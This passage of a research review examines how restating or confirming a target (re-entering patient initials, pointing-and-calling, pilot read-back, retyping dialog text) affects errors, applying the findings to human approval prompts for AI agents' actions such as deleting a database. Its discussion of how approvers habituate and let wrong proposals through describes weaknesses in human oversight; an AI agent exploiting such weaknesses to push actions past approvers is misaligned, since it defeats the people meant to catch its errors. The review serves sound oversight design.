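Other changes to the ordering system have not had this effect. A randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders found no reduction in wrong-patient orders when doctors could open only one record at a time, though many experts had expected this limit to prevent mix-ups after interruptions. Weatherford and colleagues report that some clinicians got around the limit by borrowing a colleague's login. AHRQ (2022), the US agency for research on healthcare quality, reports that alerts about drugs prescribed without a matching diagnosis on the patient's record also had no significant effect on wrong-patient events. At one of the two hospital systems, however, the alerts didn't interrupt the doctor. So the retract-and-reorder count doesn't fall with every software change, and a prompt about something else may not remind doctors to check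 the patient's identity.

Newborn intensive care was a harder test because hospitals used to record many babies under nearly identical names, such as Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones. According to a study summarised by MDedge, a medical news site, newborn intensive care units had 117.2 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, against 74.9 in other children's units. The rate fell by 48.7% after the hospital introduced re-entry. When the hospital also gave the babies more distinct names, such as Wendysgirl Jackson, the rate was 61.1% below the original. This study also compared rates over time, without random assignment.

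All three of those Babygirls are girls of about the same age with the initials BJ. If the prompt asked for the same details as in Adelman's trial, the software would often have accepted one baby's details for another, so clinicians must have caught many of the errors themselves by looking again. Restating evidently can help even when the requested details don't distinguish one target from another, but better names also help. Someone with databases called orders-prod and orders-staging could rename one of them before adding any prompt.

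### When somebody else chose the target

A doctor at the order screen decided who needed treatment before the prompt appeared, and opened a patient's record themselves. Re-entry makes them compare the patient they have in mind with the record they opened. When an agent asks for approval, the agent has selected the target, and the approver may have no expectation of their own to compare it with.

Like the doctor, the programmer who asked for an empty test database knows which target they want, so the hospital results should carry over fairly well. However, the programmer may think the agent had a reason for choosing orders-prod, while a doctor who finds the wrong record open has no such reason to doubt themselves.

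Now suppose the programmer asked the agent to fix a login error, and twenty minutes later it proposes to delete a storage volume they have never heard of. They can type the volume's name correctly, but they had no particular volume in mind, so typing the name won't show them that it's the wrong one. This is like a doctor having to enter the initials of a patient whom a colleague picked for unknown reasons. Adelman and colleagues didn't test anything like that, and there is little reason to expect a 40% reduction in such a case.

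Many approvals fall between these cases, like the flight to Lisbon, where the approver knows the city and the date but not the flight number. The hospital evidence is relevant to restating the city and date, but it gives very little basis for judging whether restating the flight number will help.

Entering the patient's initials also helps catch only one kind of error, an order for the wrong patient. In one year at the health system that Spector and colleagues studied, clinicians cancelled an order and re-entered it for a different patient 11,537 times. They cancelled an order and re-entered it for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose or frequency, 112,114 times. Not all of these same-patient changes corrected errors, but entering initials would not have helped catch the errors that they did correct. Similarly, restating the recipient of a payment does not help an approver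 catch a wrong amount.

### Photographs instead of typing

Hospitals have since found a way to remind doctors which patient they are ordering for without requiring any action. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied about 2.56 million orders at a Boston emergency department where registration staff had begun photographing patients for display at the top of their records. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without, an odds ratio of 0.72. Adjusting for differences between the groups, such as how ill the patients were, lowered the odds ratio to 0.57 (0.52 to 0.61). The equipment cost less than $1,600.

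The odds ratio of 0.57 for photographs can't be fairly compared with the 0.60 for re-entry, because nobody assigned the photographs at random and staff photographed the sickest patients less often. Across orders from the whole hospital, the odds ratio was 0.77, a smaller effect than Adelman and colleagues found for re-entry. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these events with photographs at a children's hospital system, again without random assignment. AHRQ's *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable, Scalable* describes plans for a randomised trial of photographs, led by Adelman.

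US safety guidance has nevertheless moved from typing towards photographs. ONC's *Patient Identification* (2016), a guide from the federal office for health information technology, gave re-entering the patient's initials before signing an order as an example of good practice. ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025) recommends displaying photographs throughout the record and rates this "strong", which means that studies have shown improvements. It still recommends re-entry, but mainly when photographs are unavailable. It suggests re-entry, distinct names or both for newborns, since its advice on photographs applies only to patients older than three months.

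Adelman helped revise the guide, so the revisers knew about his trial. Weatherford and colleagues, who describe the revision, cite a simulation and two large non-randomised studies in favour of photographs, and no new evidence against re-entry. Photographs probably appeal because they seem to prevent a similar share of errors without taking up the doctor's time. Salmasian and colleagues also expected them to cause less alert fatigue, but didn't measure whether doctors stop noticing the faces after a year or two.

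An agent's approval prompt could use the same idea. If the agent proposes to email the sales report to john@example.com, the prompt could show the photograph and employer of the John who owns that address. A worker who meant to send it to John from finance would see that this is a different person. Like re-entry, this depends on the approver having an independent expectation, so a photograph wouldn't help someone who has never met either John. If the agent proposes to delete the database orders-prod, the prompt could show that the last customer order arrived four seconds ago, which a programmer wouldn't expect of a test database.

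## Saying it aloud and having it checked, as practised in rail, aviation and hospitals

Doctors working alone at an order screen restate the patient's identity in writing. Railway workers, pilots and nurses often restate things aloud, using two methods that people tend to confuse. In pointing-and-calling, a worker points at an object and says its state aloud before acting. A Japanese train driver points at a signal and calls out that it is green before driving on, even when alone in the cab. In read-back, the person receiving a message repeats it aloud so that the sender can check it. A pilot given a new heading repeats it over the radio, and the controller corrects it if it's wrong.

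With pointing-and-calling, the speaker has to notice any error. Read-back adds a second person, who already knows what the message was supposed to be.

### Where 2.38 and 0.38 come from

Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013) describe the full procedure in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes*. The worker looks at a gauge, lamp or button, stretches out an arm, points with the index finger, and calls out its name or state before operating it. Japanese railway staff developed the habit themselves, the railways later made it a rule, and many other industries adopted it.

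Supporters of pointing and calling usually cite one result. According to IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, workers doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they took no special precautions. A training guide from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare gives the other rates as 1.0 with calling alone, 0.75 with pointing alone and 0.38 with both. The rate with both is 84% lower than the rate with no special precautions.

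The ministry credits these figures to the Railway Technical Research Institute in 1994. The journal report is Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto's *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”* (1996). The experiment used a colour-matching task rather than train driving. Haga (2017) explains in *How can psychology contribute to safety?* that coloured circles appeared on a screen in random order, and participants pressed the button of the same colour as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers randomly assigned them to point and call before pressing, only point, only call, or do neither.

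The group that both pointed and called made significantly fewer errors than the other groups. Calling alone also seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant. Reaction times didn't differ significantly either, which is surprising because some participants had to point and speak first. Neither Haga's account nor the ministry's chart gives the number of participants. Unless the experiment was large, error rates this low come from very few wrong presses, so the exact ratio between 2.38 and 0.38 deserves little weight.

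An approver who says "delete orders prod" is calling without pointing. The relevant result is therefore the 58% drop from 2.38 to 1.0, which is the one that might be due to chance.

A more basic difference is that the screen in the button task was always right, so a participant who saw a red circle, said "red" and pressed the red button had done everything correctly. An approver also has to judge whether what is on the screen is right.

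### Later experiments

The 1996 experiment followed up a similar one from 1965. Shinohara and colleagues report that Kiyomiya and colleagues used five signals and the same four conditions in the earlier experiment, and also found fewer errors with pointing-and-calling. In Shinohara and colleagues' own experiment, 20 people judged pairs of digits by one of three rules, and a cue before each pair showed which rule to use. When the rule kept changing, pointing at the cue and calling it out made people faster but no more accurate.

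The railway institute then tried to find out why the method works. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism's transport safety newsletter, *メルマガ「運輸安全」* (2010), describes five experiments there, and *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) also reports five. In the experiment most like approving an agent's actions, 118 participants saw a circle every second. They had to press a button when it was black, as it nearly always was, and hold back when it was white. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands and then gets a harmful one is in roughly the same position. Participants who called out the signals pressed the button on white less often.

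That is encouraging for spoken restatement, although a white circle among black ones is much easier to spot than orders-prod among names like orders-staging. The other results are more mixed:

- Pointing helped 29 people count scattered dots more accurately.
- Calling out colours helped 48 people remember the previous signal but made them worse at remembering the one three back. An approver may have to remember an instruction from several steps ago, so restating the latest proposal could conceivably get in the way.
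- About 20 people watched for rare signals for an hour. Those who pointed with a bent arm and spoke quietly made fewer errors than they did without pointing-and-calling. With a straight arm and a loud voice they made more, which the newsletter puts down to fatigue.
- Pointing reduced errors among 25 people who had to switch between comparing the values of two numbers and comparing their printed sizes. Making people wait for one second worked about as well.

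The last result fits the emergency departments where a short pause with nothing to type also cut wrong-patient orders.

Pointing also gets people to look directly at something, but they can still miss details. In *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*, Haga (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 students as they compared shapes on a screen. Students who pointed at each shape looked directly at the first one in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for those who kept still. In the final trial, the first shape was a triangle with a small gap at its tip. Three of the ten students who pointed noticed the gap, as did two of the ten who didn't. Groups of ten are too small to rule out a modest benefit from pointing.

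### Skipped calls and empty calls

In all these experiments, someone told people to point or call and watched them. Many people don't do it at work. For a thesis on building sites, *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, Hamaguchi (2021) observed a site in Osaka from 9.30 am to 3 pm on one day. Hamaguchi saw 70 tasks that called for pointing-and-calling and did not see anyone do it.

Kyoto University Hospital's survey *確認不足によるエラーに対するアンケート結果* (2016) found that reported use of pointing-and-calling was much more common in nursing units than in clinical departments. Twenty-six nursing units reported that most of their staff used it, and one reported that hardly any did. Among the clinical departments, 8 reported that most staff used it and 17 that hardly any did, although 15 departments recommended it. These figures are self-reported, so actual use may well be lower.

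The transport ministry's newsletter plausibly explains why the practice lapses or becomes a formality. Calling out mainly prevents errors in checking, but the checks are easy, such as telling a red signal from a green one, and they rarely turn up anything wrong. Workers therefore can't feel that the calling helps. People approving an agent's commands face the same problem when nearly all the commands are harmless. Shinohara and colleagues add that when workers have to call out many signals, the load can tire them and the time pressure can itself cause errors.

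Staff also leave other checks incomplete. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff who prepared and gave an opioid completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. They checked the dose most often, and 48% did so.

Software can prevent approvers from skipping the restatement, because the action won't run until they have answered, but it can't prevent them from answering without thought. Kajita (2017), in the student thesis *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, tested pointing-and-calling under time pressure and found that it still reduced errors, though participants in a hurry seemed to pay no attention to the pointing. So a call made partly by habit may still help. But Kajita also thought that pointing might have made the first of the two tasks easier, because that task involved some searching.

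*Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes a wrong-side operation that a spoken check failed to prevent. The hospital had introduced the check just before the first cut, and for a year it found no further operations on the wrong side. Eighteen months after the check began, a patient came in to have a tumour removed from the left side of the head. The team positioned him for an operation on the right and prepared the right side. The anaesthetist, the nurse and the surgeon then did the check as usual. They agreed aloud that the operation was on the left and that they had prepared the left side, but the surgeon then cut into the right.

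The senior surgeon came back from an emergency before anyone had opened the skull, looked at the scans and stopped the operation. All three people at the check had correctly answered "left" without comparing the answer with the head in front of them. An approver can likewise give the correct name without comparing it with the one on the screen.

Conductors on the New York subway use a silent version of the practice. Before opening the doors, they point at a striped board on the platform to confirm that the train has stopped in the right place. A supervisor can see whether a conductor pointed, but not whether the conductor took in where the train was.

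### Read-back between pilots and controllers

Air traffic controllers give instructions by radio, pilots repeat the important parts, and controllers listen for errors. *SCOPE* (2026) includes an exchange in which a controller told flight CCA 118 to turn right to heading 330, slightly west of north. The pilot read back "turn right 30", which is east of north, and gave the flight number as CCA 1118. A controller who hears these errors can correct them in a few seconds. Without the read-back, the first sign of a mistake would be the aircraft turning to the wrong heading.

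*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies that used recordings to measure how often this goes wrong. In studies of airport control towers from the 1990s, pilots made errors in at most 1% of read-backs, and controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. A later study of the controllers who handle aircraft near airports found errors in 6% of read-backs, and 92% of those went uncorrected. By contrast, *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites research in which controllers of aircraft en route caught up to 90% of errors.

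Across the studies, controllers missed between 10% and 90% of the errors, a range too wide to come from differences in skill alone. Chen and colleagues note that the studies used different methods, and the results also depend heavily on what counts as an error. In recordings from New York's Kennedy airport, they found that pilots sometimes changed the order of an instruction or left out an obvious turn, and controllers let this pass, probably because the meaning was clear. A strict researcher would count these as missed errors even though a controller would not.

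Few read-back errors end badly. Chen and colleagues estimate that one runway incursion, meaning an aircraft on a runway without permission, occurs for every 407,000 read-back errors. Sometimes the pilot misspeaks but still does the right thing. Controllers also keep watching aircraft after the read-back and can step in if one starts to go the wrong way. Someone who approves an AI agent's deletion of a database may have no such chance to intervene.

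In *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) examined 386 reports that pilots, controllers and others had sent to a US safety scheme, to see why errors go uncorrected. In 47% of the errors, the pilot read the instruction back wrongly and the controller didn't correct it. In 25%, there was no read-back. In another 18%, the pilot correctly repeated what was generally a wrong instruction, and the controller didn't notice the mistake. People mostly report errors that had consequences, so these percentages describe the reports and not everyday radio traffic.

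That 18% matters most for agents, because a correct restatement of a wrong instruction satisfies a restatement requirement. A controller at least has a chance of catching the error, since hearing the pilot say "runway 24" may remind them that they meant another runway.

Cardosi and colleagues also found that pilots often accept the instruction they expected instead of the one the controller gave. They recommend that pilots say what a number refers to, as in "Climbing to 230", because "Roger, 230" might refer to a heading. Designers of prompts could copy this. If an agent is about to pay 400 dollars to supplier 40, an approver who types "400" into a box marked "amount" gives stronger evidence of having understood than one who types only "400".

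A read-back preceded the worst accident in civil aviation. In March 1977, two jumbo jets, one KLM and one Pan Am, were on the same runway in thick fog at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands. The controller gave the KLM crew the route to fly after take-off, which is separate from permission to take off. The co-pilot read the route back and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller seems to have taken this to mean that the plane was waiting in position, but it was starting to move.

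According to the transport ministry's newsletter, the KLM crew believed that they had received permission to take off when they were given their route. The controller told them to wait, but the Pan Am crew were warning over the radio at the same time that they were still on the runway, and the overlap made the controller's instruction hard to hear. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the other plane was still there, and the captain dismissed the worry. The planes collided and 583 people died.

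The co-pilot had repeated the route, but the fatal misunderstanding was about something else. An approver who restates only one key field can likewise misunderstand another part of the action.

### Read-back by telephone in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed read-back from aviation for messages in which a misheard word could hurt someone. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the body that accredits American hospitals requires anyone who takes an order by telephone to write it down, read it back and get confirmation from the person who gave it. In an example from AHRQ's *Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, a nurse repeats a doctor's antibiotic order, including the dose, interval and number of days, and the doctor answers "Correct."

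*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports how many errors read-back caught at three healthcare organisations. Laboratory staff phoned through urgent test results and asked the recipient to repeat them. In 822 calls, they caught and corrected 29 errors, or 3.5%. Asking for the read-back and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call.

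That comes to about 175 minutes for 29 errors, or six minutes per error caught. The identity checks on hospital order screens took roughly one and a half to two hours per error averted, even though each check was shorter. This is mostly because the errors were rarer. Listeners got about one telephone result in 28 wrong, while doctors ordered for the wrong patient perhaps once or twice in a thousand orders. The time needed to catch each of an agent's errors will likewise depend on how often it proposes something wrong.

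Reading back seems to help the person who does it, too. Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014), in *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, watched recordings of 88 simulated emergencies in which staff had to brief an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the patient. Anaesthetists who had read an item back were about eight times as likely to know it as those who had not responded. But they chose which items to read back, probably the ones they were already attending to.

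*Ensuring Accurate, Timely Medication Orders and Reducing Errors* compares 52 ward rounds on which staff read the orders back to the team with 72 on which they didn't. At least one medication error needed correcting after 21% of the rounds with read-back and 76% of those without. The study was observational, so the teams that read back may have been more careful in other ways. Still, the gap is large, and the people listening had just decided on the orders.

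Hospitals have also been tempted to record the read-back instead of checking it. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO’s read-back requirement* quotes a manager whose hospital was considering software that would not release a result until the technician had entered "verified by read back". That comment is the same for every result, like the phrase "delete me" on AWS's website, and a technician can enter it without making the call.

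### Who knows what was meant

If a doctor orders 50 milligrams of a drug by telephone and the nurse hears 15, the nurse reads back "15" and the doctor corrects it. This works because the doctor knows what the dose should be, so the error is caught even when the nurse is sure they heard correctly.

When the programmer asked an agent to clear the test database, the agent's proposal to delete orders-prod was a kind of read-back, because it showed how the agent had interpreted the instruction. Like the doctor, the programmer knows what the instruction meant, so even a one-click prompt offers a real check if the programmer reads it. But the programmer can still let a wrong proposal through, just as controllers sometimes hear a wrong read-back and don't correct it.

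Under a restatement requirement, software does this check instead of someone better informed, and it can compare the answer only with the agent's proposal. The telephone equivalent would be a nurse reading back "15", the doctor having to repeat "15", and a machine confirming that the two numbers match. The doctor may well notice the error while saying the number, but if not, the machine would confirm the wrong number. In this respect, typing or saying a visible name is much closer to pointing-and-calling than to read-back, even though software checks the answer.

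Aviation researchers face the same limit as they automate the controller's listening. Chen and colleagues designed a system that transcribes both sides of the radio exchange and alerts the controller if they differ. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes a newer system that compares the flight's call sign, the type of command and its value. Such systems could catch many of the errors that busy controllers miss. But if a controller names the wrong runway and the pilot repeats it correctly, the two sides match and the system gives no alert. Only the controller can catch that error, by remembering which runway they meant. Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to check each read-back against their written notes on the flight, which helps because the notes don't depend on what the controller has just said.

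Blind entry, in which the approver answers before seeing the agent's choice, restores this kind of comparison. The software, rather than the doctor, checks for a difference, and unlike a busy controller it won't miss a mismatch after 50 matches in a row. The tendency to go by expectation, which gets pilots into trouble, is useful here because the software compares the approver's expectation with the agent's choice.

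Sometimes the approver isn't the person who set the task. An engineer on night duty, for example, might have to approve an action for a colleague's agent without knowing which database the colleague had in mind. With blind entry, the engineer could only guess. But the engineer can still do a true read-back by phoning the colleague and saying what the agent is about to delete.

Read-back requires the colleague to answer. Harris, Leech and colleagues found in *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure* that a hospital had no successful read-back within five minutes for 49.5% of urgent results. The figure fell to 31.3% after the hospital began phoning the doctor who had most recently written in the patient's record instead of the one who had admitted the patient.

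## Keeping attention under repetition, as tested with computer dialogs

Software always answers a call, but a restatement requirement can still fail if the approver stops paying attention. The randomised hospital trial is of limited help here because its prompts were so infrequent. Computer security researchers came closer to the pace of an agent's prompts by having people answer the same dialog (a small window that asks for a decision) repeatedly, then changing its text to see who noticed.

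*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes three online experiments, the last of which involved this kind of repetition. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The researchers tested several ways of drawing attention to one line of a dialog, which corresponds to the key field in an agent's prompt. In one version, users had to retype that line, with pasting blocked, before the button for the risky choice would work.

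### A misspelt publisher

Participants in the first experiment thought they were reviewing online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which showed a notice that the game needed Microsoft Silverlight, a browser add-on. The site then displayed what looked like a Windows dialog asking whether to install Silverlight. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and, for others, as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros replacing the letter "o".

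Of the 87 people who saw the false name in an ordinary dialog, 53 installed the software (61%). Of the 96 who had to retype the name before installing, 31 installed it (32%). The text box appeared only when they moved the mouse to the install option, so they could cancel without typing. When the publisher was the real Microsoft, the two groups installed at nearly the same rate (63% and 60%), which suggests that retyping had not simply put people off.

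Of the 31 retypers who installed, 23 could later pick the false name from a list that also contained the real one, compared with 9 of the 53 controls who installed. These 23 retypers had noticed the warning sign and installed anyway. Retyping cut the share of participants who installed after missing the false name from 51% to 8%, but the share who installed despite recognising it rose from 10% to 24%.

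These 23 people knew what the dialog contained, so their error wasn't a slip. During a pilot, people who had noticed the misspelling often told the researchers they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Others may have remembered the odd spelling from typing it without asking what it meant. A programmer who types orders-prod, notices "prod" and assumes there is a reason for it would make a similar error.

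The experiment's conditions favoured retyping in one respect. Participants had just learned from the website to expect software from Microsoft, so they could compare the name on the screen with an independent expectation, which approvers often lack.

Two other designs were simpler than retyping. One was a pop-up that asked people to look at the publisher and click OK, which amounts to a second one-click approval. It hardly helped, as 53 of 97 people still installed the software. The other printed the publisher's name in yellow on black, with nothing extra to click or type. It did much better, with 37 of 94 installing, but everyone was seeing it for the first time.

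The text around the key field matters too. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, Bravo-Lillo (2014) used the same false publisher in dialogs of different lengths, without asking people to retype anything. More people installed the software as the text got longer, up to a point, and when the security advice was moved from the beginning to the end. Approval prompts have to show more than the key field, but the extra lines can distract from it.

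### Access to every file

In the second experiment, the game requested extra permissions on the participant's computer, either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to access all files and folders, which a simple game does not need. Of the 81 people in the control group, 41 granted access to all their files, compared with 2 of the 28 people who had to retype the request before they could agree to it.

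However, consent to the harmless request also fell, from 47 of 82 people to 7 of 30. Many people seem to have backed out when they saw they would have to type. Afterwards, only 13 of the 28 people who saw the dangerous request (46%) could say what the game had asked for, compared with 37% of the controls. So a good part of the protection probably came from making consent tedious, which blocks useful actions along with harmful ones.

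The groups were also very small. If two more of the 28 retypers had consented, their consent rate would have doubled. Retyping's advantage over the ordinary dialog was not statistically significant once Bravo-Lillo and colleagues allowed for the drop in harmless consents. It became significant when they counted only people who didn't know what they had granted (0 of the 28 retypers and 34 of the 81 controls).

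### Copying an instruction and not following it

The third experiment tested repetition, and 872 people completed it. They had five minutes to answer as many dialogs as they could. At first, the "Status" line in each dialog just counted how many they had dismissed, and only the "Yes" button worked. After two and a half minutes, the "No" button started working and the status line changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early." The researchers measured how many people pressed "No" the first time they saw this message.

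About 14% of the controls responded at once. Highlighting the status line in yellow on black, which had worked well in the first experiment, made almost no difference, at 15%. The rate was 59% among those who had to wait a few seconds before they could press "Yes", and about 73% among those who had to retype the status line.

The remaining quarter or so of the retypers are the most interesting to anyone designing a restatement requirement. "Yes" didn't work until they had retyped the status line, which now told them to press "No". To carry on, they had to retype that instruction word by word and then do the opposite.

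This looks like rote restatement. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had assumed that people couldn't type the line without reading it. They were right in a sense, since the retypers must have recognised the words, but evidently people could do that without acting on them. The surgical team did something similar when it agreed aloud on the left side and then cut into the right.

Other explanations are possible. One participant understood the message but kept going because the task was fun. Others may have doubted that the message was meant for them, since the status line had been irrelevant in several earlier dialogs.

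A follow-up experiment suggests that repetition wasn't the main cause. According to Bravo-Lillo, 33 of 112 retypers copied the instruction and pressed "Yes" after seeing only one earlier dialog. They had hardly had time to form a habit. More likely, they thought their job was to get through dialogs quickly and treated the typing as part of it. An approver who wants the agent to finish may well treat typing a database's name the same way.

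It is hard to say whether approvers would do better or worse than these retypers. The message in the experiment stated outright what to do, while an approver who sees the name orders-prod can notice the error only by remembering that it should have been orders-staging. But approvers know from the start that the name matters.

### The pause or the typing

Retyping a line also slows people down, so some of its benefit could come from the delay. In the first experiment, a forced five-second wait worked just as well as retyping. Of the 96 people who had to wait, 30 installed the software with the false publisher, compared with 31 of the 96 who had to retype. But the wait involved more than a delay, because a yellow highlight spread across the dialog to the publisher's name during it.

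In the third experiment, the same kind of wait raised the response rate from 14% to 59%, and retyping raised it to 73%. On these figures, waiting alone produced about three quarters of the gain from retyping, though the difference between the two could be due to chance (*p* = 0.067).

But the groups hadn't answered the same number of dialogs. Retyping is so slow that the median retyper had answered 6 when the message changed, compared with 15 for those who had to wait and 54 for the controls. The researchers also ran a control group that saw only 22 dialogs, and 13% of them responded, but nobody tested controls after 6.

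Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), fixed this by repeating the experiment with 2,567 people and varying how many dialogs came before the change. Participants saw 1, 3 or 20 dialogs, or answered dialogs for 150 seconds. The table shows the share who pressed "No" the first time the message told them to, calculated from the counts in Bravo-Lillo's thesis. Each figure is based on 99 to 114 people.

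| Before pressing "Yes", the user had to | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 | After 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 47% | 40% | 21% | 7% |
| do nothing, but the line was yellow on black | 51% | 46% | 14% | 12% |
| wait while a highlight moved to the line | 83% | 80% | 60% | 44% |
| swipe the mouse across the line | 58% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| retype the line | 71% | 76% | 87% | 87% |

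The proportion of controls who responded fell by a little more than half between 1 and 20 dialogs, and to about a seventh of its starting value in the group that answered dialogs for 150 seconds. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues summarise the controls' result as a threefold drop in this proportion, but the counts fit a threefold drop in the odds of responding between 1 and 20 dialogs.

People who had to swipe across the changed text, however, responded at about the same rate throughout, and those who had to retype it responded more often after 20 dialogs than after one.

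The table is also the best available evidence on whether the pause alone explains the benefit of retyping. After a single dialog, people who had to wait did better than people who had to type, so the pause could account for the whole benefit at that point. After 20 dialogs, waiting had lost much of its effect but retyping had not. Retypers then outdid the controls by 66 percentage points, and waiting accounted for 39 of them. After 150 seconds, it accounted for 37 of 80. A designer could reasonably use a short delay for a prompt that an approver is expected to see once a month, but typing seems to have an advantage when prompts come in bursts.

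A likely reason is that people can learn to look elsewhere during a forced pause, but they have to look at a line to copy it. Typing also took longer, however. By the 20th dialog, the median retyper needed 13 seconds and the median person in the waiting group needed 7. None of these experiments compared typing with a wait of the same length, so the extra time may explain part of typing's advantage. In the second experiment, a ten-second wait was no better than a five-second one at getting people to refuse the dangerous request in particular, but those groups had fewer than 40 people each.

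The effect of the pause faded in the dialog experiments, but a 2.5-second pause in emergency departments kept most of its effect for two years. Differences between the settings may explain this. Doctors in the emergency departments had minutes or hours between prompts, and the patient's name on the screen mattered every time. In the dialog experiments, people answered one prompt after another, and the status line was useless until it changed.

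### Boredom as an incentive

Bravo-Lillo suggests that retypers rose from 71% to 87% because they grew tired of the task and more eager to end it. The message gave them a way out, which mattered more to people facing several more minutes of typing than to people who only had to click. Copying out pointless sentences can hardly have made the retypers more attentive.

This makes the result less reassuring for agent approvals. If boredom improved the retypers' results, it may also have hidden a decline in their attention. Boredom would help an approver much less, because noticing a wrong action usually makes more work for them. A programmer who sees that the agent is about to delete orders-prod has to stop it, find out what went wrong and give new instructions, so a programmer who wants to go home has a reason not to look too closely.

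Annoyed participants may also have clicked "No" without reading the message. The button was greyed out at first and became available when the text changed, so someone looking for a way to avoid more typing might have tried it right then. An agent's prompt has no such clue, because the button for refusing is always available.

### Swiping retested

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran part of the 2014 experiment with the original software. They tested the ordinary dialog and the swipe, but left out retyping because it had annoyed participants and taken far longer. Like retyping, swiping across a line had seemed unaffected by repetition, but it isn't a restatement because the user doesn't reproduce anything.

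This time, swiping did seem to become less effective with repetition. The share of swipers who responded at once was 55% after one dialog, 44% after three and 37% after twenty. Among controls, the share fell from 28% to 22% and then 15%. Swiping was still better than clicking at every stage, but the odds of responding roughly halved in both groups. Busse and colleagues suggest that the population of online workers may have changed since the original study, or that more of them had become used to taking part in research.

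The finding that retyping stays effective despite repetition comes from the same 2014 experiment, and this replication didn't test it. Retypers had a larger lead than swipers in 2014, so their whole advantage is less likely to disappear. Even so, treating 87% as an established figure would be unwise.

Busse and colleagues also ran a version in which carelessness appeared to cost money. Participants were to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse all others. In some groups, each correct acceptance added 2.5 or 10 cents to a bonus of up to 50 cents, and accepting a message from an unknown signer reduced the bonus to zero, though everyone could collect the full amount afterwards. The bonus lowered the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. After 20 harmless dialogs, at least half of the participants without a bonus accepted the first bad message they saw, while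 most of those with a bonus never accepted one.

In this version, swiping did cancel out the rise in wrong choices after 20 harmless dialogs, so the evidence on swiping is mixed. The effect of the bonus is clearer, and it suggests that experiments with nothing at stake underestimate how careful people can be. Approvers usually have more to lose than 50 cents. But these participants knew that bad messages were coming and had an on-screen counter to remind them of their bonus, while a programmer approving the day's fortieth command has no such warning or reminder.

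### Weeks instead of minutes

All these dialog experiments fit repetition into a few minutes, whereas approvers may work with an agent for months. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday, the students installed and reviewed three apps on their own Android phones, using an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. They saw about five lists a day, and more than a third of the lists included one of the four.

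At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. Those whose lists always had the same design refused only 55% by the end. The store kept changing the list's appearance for the others, sometimes with animations, and they still refused 76%.

The students saw five lists a day, far fewer than many agents' users see, and bad requests were far more common than they should be from a decent agent. Attention still fell a lot, which is a bad sign for approval prompts in general. But repetition may not have caused all of the drop, since students who refused an app had to find another one, and nothing bad happened to those who accepted.

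The students' results also bear on one argument for restatement, that people can't answer by habit if the key field keeps changing. Even students whose lists always looked the same saw different permissions from app to app, and they still heeded them less and less. Changing the content evidently doesn't hold people's attention if they can approve it with the same tap. A restatement requirement forces approvers to do something with the content, which the students didn't have to do.

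In a companion experiment, Vance and colleagues tracked the eyes and brain activity of 15 people who looked at security warnings on five consecutive days. Each time a warning reappeared, people tended to look at fewer points on it. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week. An approver may therefore be somewhat more alert to the first prompts of the morning than to the last ones the evening before. Attention declined less for warnings whose appearance kept changing.

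Designers can vary the response as well as the appearance. *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, 2007) proposed dialogs that delay the user's input and keep changing its required form. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, people in the laboratory study ignored risky messages less often when the answer buttons appeared in random positions. An agent's prompt could ask the approver to type the database's name one time and select it from a list the next. This should make the prompt harder to answer automatically, but it would also make it slower and more irritating.

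None of these experiments had anyone retype text for more than about ten minutes. The closest thing to long-term evidence on restating comes from railways and building sites, where some workers' calls become a formality or stop altogether. To find out whether typing stays effective for longer, researchers would have to require approvers to restate a real agent's proposals for several months and occasionally insert a wrong but harmless one.

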